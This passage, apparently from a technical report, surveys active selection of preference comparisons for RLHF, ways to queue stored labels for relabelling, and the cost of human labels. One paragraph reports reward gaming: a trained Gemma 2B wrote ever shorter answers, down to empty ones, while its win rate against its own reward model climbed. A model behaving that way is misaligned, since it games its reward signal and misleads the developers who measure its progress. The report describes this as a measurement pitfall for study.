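Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than one based on width. Suppose 100 pairs have no features in common, so a label on one gives no information about the others. The true gap is 1 in 99 pairs and 0.1 in the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width needs about $100/0.1^2$, or 10,000 labels, because it keeps labelling all the pairs until it has settled the hardest one. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling each pair once its winner is clear, so it needs about $100 + 1/0.1^2$, or 200 labels.

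Real comparisons share many features, so the advantage should usually be smaller. The objection also has less force against Shen and colleagues' version of D-optimal design, which uses $p(1-p)$ to give a low weight to pairs that look lopsided, though it doesn't directly consider whether a pair's winner is settled. If we treat the half-widths in the example as standard errors, that version gives D a score of 0.07 and E a score of 0.15, so it would also choose E.

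Research outside preference learning gives the objection some support. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that active learning on classification tasks benefited most from measuring disagreement about which label was most likely. By that measure, an ensemble whose members put the probability that response A is preferred anywhere from 60% to 95% shows no disagreement, because they all pick A.

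However, knowing which response wins isn't always enough, because reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score gap. A gap of 2 affects training differently from a gap of 6. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that they haven't established how a more accurate reward model affects the final policy.

Their rule can also use many labels on near-ties. The proof assumes that no pair is exactly tied, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 takes about 100 times as many labels as a gap of 1. Getting the winner right in a near-tie is hardly worth that many labels. A developer could cap the labels used on similar pairs, or remove likely near-ties first, as Singhal and colleagues do.

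### Letting the model label the easy pairs

A developer can also label every comparison but ask people about only the uncertain ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) combines this approach with DPO. A person labels the pair when the gap between the two DPO scores is below a threshold, and otherwise the model's own prediction becomes the label.

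At the main threshold of 1.5, people would see the pairs where the model gives the higher-scoring response less than an 82% chance of being preferred. One equation in the paper reverses the two cases, but the results confirm which version is correct. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.8 increased the number of labels requested from 16,000 to 43,000, out of about 62,000 pairs.

The score gap from a single model can't distinguish pair A from pair B, so this method would send both to raters. The theoretical version measures uncertainty more directly, by how well earlier comparisons cover the difference in features between the two responses. That measure assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, so Ji and colleagues replaced it with the score gap for language models.

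Singhal and colleagues use an ensemble to decide which prompts need outside labels. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each of 20 ensemble members picks its favourite. If $\hat p_j$ is the share of members that pick response $j$, the vote entropy is

$$-\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j$$

The entropy is zero if all the members pick the same response and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. The algorithm divides each batch of prompts into a high-entropy group and a low-entropy group, using the cut-off that separates them best. In the main experiment, between 19% and 66% of a batch fell in the high-entropy group.

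Prompts in that group go to an oracle, a separate reward model used in place of human raters. For each one, the algorithm takes the response that one randomly chosen ensemble member scores highest and compares it with the response for which the members' estimates of the score gap vary most. For the other prompts, it picks the pair about which the ensemble is most confident and uses the ensemble's label.

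In a check on 6,381 pairs, the oracle agreed with only 76.4% of the ensemble's labels. The oracle always gives the same answer to the same pair, so inconsistent rating can't explain the disagreements. The researchers used the ensemble's labels to train the policy but not the ensemble itself, which would have learned from its own mistakes. A developer should take the same precaution, and also send some of the "easy" pairs to people to find out how often the model is wrong.

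### A random start, varied batches and a measurement sample

An acquisition rule can't rank comparisons sensibly until the model it relies on has had some training. DPO scores are all zero before training because the policy is still identical to its starting model, so Muldrew and colleagues' gap rule can't rank anything in the first round. Singhal and colleagues collected oracle labels on 1,024 prompts before they applied their selection rules. With human raters, the starting set should be a random sample of recent prompts, because a set drawn from one topic would teach the model nothing about the others.

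Batches need variety as well. Raters work in parallel, so the developer has to choose hundreds of comparisons before seeing any of the new labels. If the highest-scoring pair is about a tenant's deposit, the next 50 may be too, and the first few labels would make most of the others unnecessary.

D-optimal design accounts for this automatically if the developer updates $\Sigma$ after adding each pair to the batch, which requires the pair's features but not its label. For example, a pair whose outcome is a toss-up and whose $x^\top\Sigma\,x$ is 4 has a score of $\log 2$, or 0.69. Once that pair is in the batch, an identical one scores only 0.41, while a toss-up with equally uncertain but unrelated features still scores 0.69.

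*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) adds a term that rewards batches covering a wide range of prompts. According to the paper, this may favour nonsensical prompts, because they can look unlike the rest of the dataset. A simpler way to keep batches varied is to remove near-copies and limit the number of comparisons from each topic.

The developer should also choose some comparisons at random and record which ones they are. Suppose the reward model is right about 72% of random comparisons and 55% of those selected because the model was uncertain about them. If selected comparisons make up 80% of a batch, the model's accuracy on the whole batch is about 58%. A developer who compares that with an earlier 72% on random comparisons could wrongly conclude that the data have gone out of date, when the accuracy fell because the comparisons are harder.

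In a round of 2,000 comparisons, the developer could choose 1,500 with the acquisition rule and 500 at random, keeping 200 of the random ones out of training for testing. The random comparisons also show whether the model is overconfident. If it gave one response a 95% chance of being preferred in each of 100 random pairs, raters should disagree with it on about five. If they disagree on 20, the model is confidently wrong about a group of comparisons that resemble pair C, which rules based on entropy or variance would rarely have sent to raters.

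Adaptive selection can also undermine statistical guarantees. The confidence interval that Zhao and Jun use assumes that earlier labels did not influence which comparisons came next. Their full algorithm therefore ends by collecting new labels for all the comparisons selected in its main rounds, and fits the final reward model only to the new labels. This roughly doubles the labelling in those rounds, which few developers would want to pay for. Their simpler algorithm skips this step, and developers can check the result more cheaply with a random test set.

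### Ordering a relabelling queue

For stored comparisons, the developer wants to find labels that are probably wrong. They can start by scoring each label with a reward model trained on recent comparisons. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability $q$, the score is $-\log q$, which is also the training loss. Improbable labels score highest, but toss-ups also score fairly high, and relabelling them would mostly produce more disagreement.

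*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) ranks labels by how likely they are to be wrong and moves ambiguous cases down the queue. Applied to comparisons, the score could be

$$-\log q - H(q)$$

| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Surprise | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
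| 95% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

The model that calculates $q$ must not have been trained on the label it is checking, or it may reproduce that label. The developer can train on recent data only, or split the old data into five parts and check each part with a model trained on the other four. Models trained on old labels can't reveal a change that affected all of those labels, so they are better for finding isolated errors than outdated standards. Checking whether an ensemble agrees on $q$ also helps, because a low average with widely varying predictions may mean that the recent data don't cover the topic.

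Comparisons affected by a known change to the labelling standard, such as the rule about suicide hotlines, should go to the front of the queue whatever their score. For the rest, the developer can multiply positive scores by the weights used to rebalance topics in training, so raters spend less time on subjects users now rarely ask about.

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) suggests reserving part of the labelling budget for this kind of repair. In its example, annotators label 10,000 items once, then label the 1,000 most suspicious items twice more, and each of those items gets the majority label of its three. Besides surprise, the paper considers two signs of a wrong label: a low margin over the next most likely label during training, and a large distance from the rest of the data.

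*Active label cleaning* tested a relabelling queue in simulations with photographs and chest X-rays, and found that its ranking needed substantially fewer new labels than choosing at random. Those experiments concerned labels that were wrong from the start, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences that have changed. Unlike an X-ray label, which usually has a correct answer, a surprising preference may be a sincere minority view. A queue like this sends minority views to the front, where a majority vote is likely to overrule them. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping all three labels and checking whether the overturned choices come mostly from particular groups of raters.

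## Whether active selection saves labels

Researchers have had mixed results with active learning since the early days of RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. An ensemble of three reward models predicted which clip the rater would prefer, and the rater saw the 10% of candidate pairs on which the predictions varied most. In tests that used labels computed from each task's true score instead of human labels, this selection rule did worse than random selection on some tasks.

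Another test in the same paper gave a clearer result. Performance was poor when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, so rallies became very long. Collecting fresh comparisons and choosing among them are separate decisions, but later studies have often changed both at once.

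### Online training and selection

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a more than tenfold saving in labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model, and compared four training schemes using up to 200,000 labels. The labels came from a reward model, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, rather than from human raters.

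| Scheme | Source of the responses | When the models are updated | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Once all the labels are in | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Policy from the last update | After every 25,600 labels, retraining from the start | Two random responses |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Two of 16 responses, at random |
| Online with selection | Current policy | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 on which an ensemble's predictions vary most |

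Online training with selection matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. But the two differ in much more than selection. Both online schemes add a small constant to the training signal, because without it performance collapsed partway through. They also train the policy on the responses the reward model ranks best and worst out of 16, while the offline scheme uses random pairs.

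Isolating the effect of selection requires comparing the two online schemes. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and selection each bring very large gains, but they show the difference between the schemes only as a gap between two curves and don't say how many labels selection saved on its own. They say earlier research on active exploration achieved gains of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts.

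A developer who buys labels in weekly batches can learn little from the tenfold figure. The periodic scheme first updated its policy after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 it was still the same as the offline scheme. None of the four schemes updated the policy every few thousand labels, as a developer with weekly deliveries might. Fully online training would update the policy about 310 times over 20,000 labels, and raters would have to wait for new responses after every 64.

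Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, in which a million labels with online training and selection would match a billion labels with offline training. This is an extrapolation, since no run used more than 200,000 labels. They fitted each scheme's win rate against the starting policy with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the results. The projection assumes that the offline curve still holds at 5,000 times the largest dataset tested. It is also sensitive to $b$. For the gain to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large with selection as in offline training. If it were 1.8 times as large, the projected gain would be about 230-fold.

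### Large savings for DPO, smaller ones for reward models

Melikidze and colleagues varied only how they chose pairs of answers, keeping the prompts and the training the same. Thirty language models answered each of about 60,000 prompts, a rule picked two of the answers, and an AI judge scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then used each set of comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

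The table shows the average difference between the judge's scores for the two responses, followed by the percentage-point improvement over the untrained starting model. The DPO column averages four tests, one each for maths, instruction following and truthfulness, plus AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's. The reward model column is for RewardBench 2.

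| How the pair was chosen | Score difference | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Random | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 1.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB are the two selection rules that look for a wide gap in quality between responses. DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either rule than with 60,000 chosen at random or by the standard bandit rules. The standard rules did worse than random choice. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB often paired two strong responses, which gave DPO little to learn from.

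The method in the last row of the table needed no labels. It pairs a response from a large model with one from a much smaller model in the same family and assumes the large model's is better. This gave the highest DPO score, so much of the benefit of wide gaps may come from showing the policy good and bad answers side by side, regardless of who labels them. However, the method produced by far the worst reward model, and it can't teach a preference that the large model doesn't already follow, such as a new rule about suicide hotlines.

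The saving for reward models was smaller, with 40,000 actively selected comparisons needed to match the full set of 60,000 chosen without active learning. Even that advantage over random choice is uncertain. The researchers tried 12 settings for each active rule and kept the best on RewardBench 2, the same test they used to report the results. Random choice had no such settings to tune. Over five repeats, reward models gained an average of 27.7 points with DRTS and 28.2 with DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 27.8 reported for random choice, though the repeats may not have used the settings tuned for reward models. The DPO gains held up better, averaging 11.4 points with DRTS and 10.1 with DeltaUCB, more than twice the gain from random choice.

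Shen and colleagues got better results for reward models. They tested eight methods on two datasets, with responses from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the two versions of D-optimal design did best. Both worked better with batches of 125 labels than with batches of 1,000, because smaller batches let the reward model update the selection more often. Retraining took only a few minutes, since the reward model was a small network on top of fixed features. Zhao and Jun also report that their rules needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets.

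A developer can select prompts instead of pairs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, had the policy write five responses to each prompt and used an existing reward model to predict the preference in every pair. They ranked prompts by how much these predictions varied. A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" ranks low because the answers are nearly the same. Training on the top half instead of a random half raised win rates by 0 to 3.4 points across two models, two datasets and two automatic tests.

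Guo and colleagues also found that training on the top 10% of prompts gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for the whole dataset. But they didn't train on a random 10%, so we can't tell whether selection helped or any tenth of the data would have been enough. They describe the labels as human, but the dataset, UltraFeedback, consists of AI feedback.

### Where random choice did as well

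*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which selects first for uncertain prompts and then for wide gaps in DPO score. The tests used online DPO with four models of up to 7 billion parameters, and covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. Reward models and models from the GPT-5 family supplied the labels and judged the results.

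The study covers 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three training runs for each. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of them and the selection rule in 10, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. With GPT-5 models as judges, random choice led in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 points. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with the selection rule and 9 seconds with random choice.

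Selection did seem to prevent some runs from collapsing. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness with random pairs, its average accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, it barely changed. Results varied widely between runs, which suggests that random choice severely damaged the model in some runs but not in others.

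But this protection was unreliable. With one judge on the instruction-following task, Llama 3B lost 9.4 points on average with selection and gained 1.1 without it. With another judge on the same task, Gemma 2B lost more than 9 points either way. A developer worried about collapse would do better to test the policy's general abilities during training and stop training if they fall.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, detecting hate speech on TikTok. None of its four selection rules reliably beat random choice, with either human or AI labels. The entropy-based rule did slightly better than random choice in 11 of 12 comparisons, so selection may have helped a little, but not enough to save many labels.

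### Why the results differ

The pool of responses is probably part of the explanation. Melikidze and colleagues drew theirs from models ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so there was nearly always a bad answer to pair with a good one. When they kept only the 15 largest models, the DPO gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7, less than random pairs from the full pool had given. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models kept most of the gain, at 9.0 points. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, all the candidates came from the current policy, so a selection rule had less variation to exploit. But Asghari and colleagues also took all their candidates from the current policy and did see a benefit, so the pool can't be the whole explanation.

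The rules also used different information. Oh and colleagues' rule used the policy's own scores, while Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble on a strong public reward model already trained on other preference data. Their count of 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons leaves out the labels used to train that model. That count is reasonable for a developer who already has a good reward model, but a team without one should expect to save fewer labels.

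The baselines differ too. Asghari and colleagues got their tenfold figure by comparing selection with offline training on responses from an old policy. Oh and colleagues compared selection with random pairs from the current policy, which are much harder to improve on. A developer whose comparisons all come from an old policy is likely to gain more from generating new responses than from choosing cleverly among the old ones.

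Changing the training method can matter more than changing the selection rule. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their DPO experiment with SimPO, a related method that scores responses by their average probability per token. With SimPO, random pairs gained 16.6 points and DRTS gained 18.1, a difference about as large as the typical variation between SimPO runs. Random pairs with SimPO also did better than the best selection rule with DPO. But they needed a large dataset to do so, while DRTS reached its best results with far fewer comparisons.

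The benefit of active selection also depends on how researchers measure success. In Melikidze and colleagues' main DPO experiment, DRTS raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 25.9 points, compared with 7.7 for random selection. On maths, the gains were 5.5 and 2.4 points. A developer who cares mainly about maths would therefore see a much smaller benefit than the average.

Win rates can also rise while the policy gets worse. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma 2B wrote shorter and shorter answers until all 16 sampled responses were empty. Meanwhile, its win rate rose from 50% to over 70%, as judged by the reward model it was trained against. If a selection rule speeds up this kind of increase, it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to improve the policy.

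### Few of the labels came from people

Apart from the hate-speech study, these experiments provide little evidence about human labels. Christiano and colleagues used human raters in their main experiments, but not when they compared their rule with random choice. Asghari, Oh, Shen, Melikidze and their colleagues used reward models or AI judges to label the pairs.

Simulated raters can make selection look better than it would be with people. Asghari and colleagues' simulated rater made choices with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, which their reward model also assumed. Human raters get tired, misread answers and disagree about what counts as better. On most of the Atari games in Christiano and colleagues' study, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

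This matters most for rules that select close calls, because people seem to contradict themselves more often on slight preferences than on strong ones. Rules that select pairs with wide gaps should be less affected by this kind of noise, but none of these studies tested that with human raters.

A developer can run the missing test on a small scale. Raters label 1,000 selected comparisons and 1,000 random ones from the same period, and the developer trains one policy on each set. Other raters compare the two policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts without knowing which policy produced each answer. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a large benefit. Whatever the result, the developer can add both sets of labels to the training data.

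### Do selected comparisons help the next model?

A developer may use the same comparisons for years, long after replacing the model that chose them. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes a 2009 warning by Burr Settles, author of a standard survey of active learning, that selected data are tied to the type of model that selected them and may be less useful to another type. Randomly chosen data don't have this problem.

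*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) tested whether training data chosen by one model also suit a different model. For every pairing of the models it studied, it compared training on the selected data with training on random data. The second model sometimes did worse with the selected data. Among older designs, for example, a convolutional network could learn more from random examples than from those chosen by a recurrent network.

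Modern language models are more alike, since nearly all of them are transformers. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that data selected using one transformer generally worked reasonably well for training another. Transfer worked best when the selection method led different models to choose similar examples in a similar order. The gains from selection could still disappear or reverse when the two models differed in which examples they learned easily.

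Some evidence for preference data is also encouraging. Melikidze and colleagues used a version of Alibaba's Qwen to select comparisons for training a version of Meta's Llama. The selected comparisons helped even though the models came from different families. But both models were from the same period, and the researchers didn't test whether comparisons chosen for one generation of a policy help the next.

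The next generation may be weak on different topics. Suppose an old reward model's predictions were uncertain on tenancy law and confident on tax, so its selection rule sent raters hundreds of tenancy questions and almost no tax questions. If the new model already handles tenancy law well but makes mistakes about tax, those comparisons will help little. A random sample would have covered both topics in proportion to their use.

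When a new model arrives, the developer can take equal numbers of selected and random comparisons from the same months, train a reward model on each set, and test both on fresh random comparisons. This requires each record to include the rule that selected it and the version of the model that applied the rule. If the two reward models do equally well, the selected comparisons are still worth keeping, but the developer should count only the savings from the first model when deciding whether to use selection again.

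### When the saving is worth the cost

If $c$ is the price of a label and $K$ is the extra cost of selection, including computing and staff time, the net saving is

$$c\,(N_{\text{random}} - N_{\text{selected}}) - K$$

where the two $N$s are the numbers of labels needed to reach the same quality. Saving 10,000 labels is worth $50,000 if each costs $5, but only $100 if an AI judge supplies them at one cent each.

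Selection has to cost less than the labels it saves. Melikidze and colleagues used about 600 GPU-hours to generate 30 responses to each of their 60,000 prompts, so 10,000 prompts would take about 100 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is $300, three times what the saved labels would cost at one cent each. If building and testing the system also takes $10,000 of staff time, the total rises to $10,300.

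| Price per label | Value of 10,000 labels saved | Net saving after $10,300 of costs |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $50,000 | $39,700 |
| $1 | $10,000 | −$300 |
| $0.01 | $100 | −$10,200 |

The break-even price is $1.03 per label. The staff cost falls mostly on the first round, so a developer who repeats the process every few months can break even at a lower price. But the saving is uncertain. If labels cost $5 each, a one-in-four chance of saving 10,000 of them is worth $12,500 on average, which barely covers the cost.

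Slow selection matters much less when people supply the labels. The selection rule Oh and colleagues tested added 172 seconds to each cycle. If a cycle covers 64 comparisons, the extra computing costs about 0.2 cents per label at the same GPU price. That is trivial for a $5 label but raises the price of a one-cent label by about a fifth.

Selected comparisons may also cost more to label, because close calls take longer to judge. Suppose a developer needs either 20,000 random comparisons or 10,000 selected ones, and each selected one takes 50% longer to label. If a random label costs $5 and a selected one $7.50, the totals are $100,000 and $75,000. Selection then saves $25,000 in labelling costs, rather than the $50,000 it would save if every label cost $5.

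In a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, five thousand labels on one-second Atari clips took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a training run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Chatbot answers take much longer to judge, so each label avoided saves more. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, active selection reduced the cost of human labelling, but labelling a large dataset with AI was still cheaper.

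## What labels cost and how to buy good ones

Data vendors rarely publish a price per comparison. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 but doesn't say how many comparisons it covered. Each would cost $10 if it covered 50,000 and $50 if it covered 10,000. A developer therefore has to estimate the price from what raters earn, how long they take and how much of their work is usable.

### What goes into the price

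Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), about people who produce training data, mentions copywriting work advertised from $45 an hour.

Developers pay the vendor more than the raters receive. Mercor, which supplies experts to OpenAI, Anthropic and others, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). At that rate, a developer pays $1.50 for each dollar a rater receives.

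The table shows the estimated cost of one usable comparison, assuming that a general rater paid $45 an hour takes 10 minutes and a lawyer paid $400 an hour takes 30. The estimate also assumes that a second person checks one comparison in ten, that the developer pays for all the work but discards 15% of it, and that writing and testing the instructions costs $20,000 for 10,000 general comparisons and $10,000 for 500 legal ones.

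| Cost per usable comparison | General rater | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's pay | $7.50 | $200 |
| Vendor's share | $3.75 | $100 |
| Checking | $1.13 | $30 |
| Rejected work | $2.18 | $58 |
| Instructions | $2.00 | $20 |
| Total | $16.56 | $408 |

The rater's pay is less than half the total in both columns. Instructions are a small item, but poor ones make the other items more expensive. If vague wording raised the share of rejected work from 15% to 40%, each general comparison would cost about $6 more. Over 10,000 comparisons, that would add $61,000, three times what the developer spent on the instructions.

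The table leaves out delay, which does the most harm when the policy changes before the labels arrive. Stopping and restarting a project is also expensive. One writer in the 凤凰网 account joined a project in which several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it. The project paused two days after the writer started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. To resume such a project, a developer may have to recruit and train new raters.

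### Why better models make labels more expensive

Longer answers cost more to label because they take longer to read. At 240 words a minute, a rater needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers and 25 minutes to read two 3,000-word reports. At $67.50 an hour, including the vendor's share, reading costs $2.81 for the answers and $28.13 for the reports, not counting time spent checking facts.

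Mistakes also become harder to spot. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) cites a study that found flaws in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". Once a model can write a plausible contract, a general rater can judge the contract's tone and layout but may not notice an unenforceable clause. The developer then needs a lawyer, whose comparison costs 25 times as much as a general rater's in the table above.

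Only some comparisons need an expert. To find out which, a developer can ask lawyers to judge 50 comparisons that general raters have already labelled. If the two groups nearly always agree on questions about tone but often disagree about enforceability, only the enforceability questions need to go to lawyers.

### Checking what the vendor delivers

A good first batch doesn't guarantee a good delivery. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes an order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through several layers of subcontractors. By the end, the price per item had fallen to 1.5 to 3 yuan (22 to 44 cents). Workers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. A developer who inspected only the start of such a delivery would have approved it, though this is a single anecdotal report.

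Checks should therefore cover a random sample of the whole delivery. The developer can also mix comparisons with obvious answers into each rater's work. Someone who clicks at random has less than a 1% chance of getting 16 or more out of 20 right, while someone who is right 95% of the time will almost always do so. These easy comparisons won't catch a subcontractor who has a language model do the labelling, because the model will get them right too.

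According to the same article, large Chinese developers now train models with and without each supplier's data and permanently drop suppliers whose data bring no improvement. This tests whether the data improve the model, which is what the developer is paying for, whoever produced the labels. It works best on large deliveries, since the effect of a few hundred comparisons would be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

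Lambert also warns that vendors often discount the first batches, so the first invoice is a poor guide to the full cost. Some vendors, Lambert reports, have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert adds that default contracts often forbid the buyer to release anything made with the data, which matters to a team that plans to publish its model.

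### How much the industry spends

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang, 2025) estimates that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models in 2024. The figure is the combined estimated revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, divided by the reported computing costs of models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

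Both parts of the calculation inflate the ratio. Vendor revenue includes sales to customers who trained none of those models, and it covers written answers, scoring criteria and other data as well as comparisons. The computing costs are only for each model's final training run, so they leave out earlier research and data centre construction. Those omissions are large. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and perhaps $19 billion in 2026.

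Zhu and Kang also cite MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model whose reinforcement learning used about 140,000 samples and $500,000 of computing. They assume a price of $100 per sample for data labelled by people, which brings the data to $14 million, or 28 times the cost of the computing. MiniMax did not disclose what it paid. The data would have cost less than the computing at any price below $3.57 per sample.

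In more recent figures, the labelling industry looks large but still small beside the developers' other costs. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that develop AI models. In the same six months, Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), though that may include the cost of serving customers.

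In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that spending across all data vendors is roughly $7 billion a year and expects it to pass $100 billion by 2030. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 at about $19 billion, more than twice willdepue's yearly estimate for all data vendors.

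Spending may also be a poor measure of how much human labels contribute to progress. Researching better ways to produce data is different from paying people to label individual examples, and it can lead to progress without many more labels. AI can also help produce data faster. Much labelling requires sound judgement but no more expertise than the model has, and skills learned in one field can carry over to another where nobody has bought labels.

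willdepue takes the opposite view, crediting OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity partly to focused data collection. But those companies also spent heavily on research and computing, so their success in these fields can't settle how much the purchased data contributed.

None of these totals shows spending on comparisons alone. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US labelling firms, but that includes other kinds of data, some of which cost far more than comparisons. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of how a user worked through a task.

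### What more comparisons buy

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), doubling the number of summary comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by 1.1%. This result applies to datasets of between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, but it is sometimes credited to Apple and said to apply beyond 65,000. The Apple paper, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), only cites OpenAI's result.

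Each doubling of the number of comparisons costs twice as much as the last, even when the gain stays the same. At $15 per comparison, going from 8,000 to 16,000 costs $120,000, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 costs $480,000 for the same 1.1% gain.

In Shen, Sharma and Qin's own experiments, the gain from doubling the training data varied with the dataset and the size of the model. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. The gain per doubling was highest for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4% to 4.7%, and larger models gained less than smaller ones. These gains were measured on test comparisons from the same dataset. On RewardBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, adding data often didn't help and sometimes made the models worse. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF produced a better reward model than 140,000 from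 an older Anthropic dataset.

Pooling datasets can be equally disappointing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9 across seven tests, while one trained on a version of UltraFeedback alone averaged 68.8. But large collections can help. Shen, Sharma and Qin point out that the accuracy of Meta's reward models for Llama 2 was still rising at 2.9 million comparisons.

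In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the policy became noticeably worse when the share of newly collected prompts used to train it rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper attributes this to a scarcity of good prompts.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Does RLHF Scale?* with an earlier generation of models. They advised training the reward model on as much varied data as possible, but the policy on a moderate number of good prompts. Adding new prompts helped the reward model more than adding responses to existing ones. Policies improved quickly early in training and then gained little from extra data, even though their reward scores kept rising. Larger policies also gained less from a reward model of fixed size.

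These results are now mainly of historical interest. Hou and colleagues used GLM models of 9 to 200 billion parameters and tested them partly on school mathematics. Their pessimism about scaling up RLHF was based on the methods of 2024, when OpenAI had just released o1, its first reasoning model.

A developer can estimate how much more comparisons would improve accuracy by training reward models on a quarter, half and all of the comparisons it already owns. Suppose 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons give accuracies of 67%, 69% and 70%. The last doubling added one point, so the next will probably add at most one, and it would cost about $150,000. If accuracy is still low on one topic, new comparisons on that topic should be better value than another 10,000 across all topics.

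### More comparisons or more votes?

With a budget for 3,000 labels, a developer can buy one vote on each of 3,000 comparisons or three votes on each of 1,000. Suppose raters judge independently and each picks the better response 75% of the time. The majority of three votes is right if at least two of them are, which happens with probability

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 = 0.84$$

Accuracy therefore rises from 75% to 84%, but the developer gets only a third as many comparisons. To weigh one against the other, let $a$ be the accuracy of a label. Counting a right label as 1 and a wrong one as −1, the average label is worth $2a-1$. Random errors partly cancel out across many labels, with the noise in the average shrinking in proportion to the square root of their number. The signal in $n$ labels is therefore roughly

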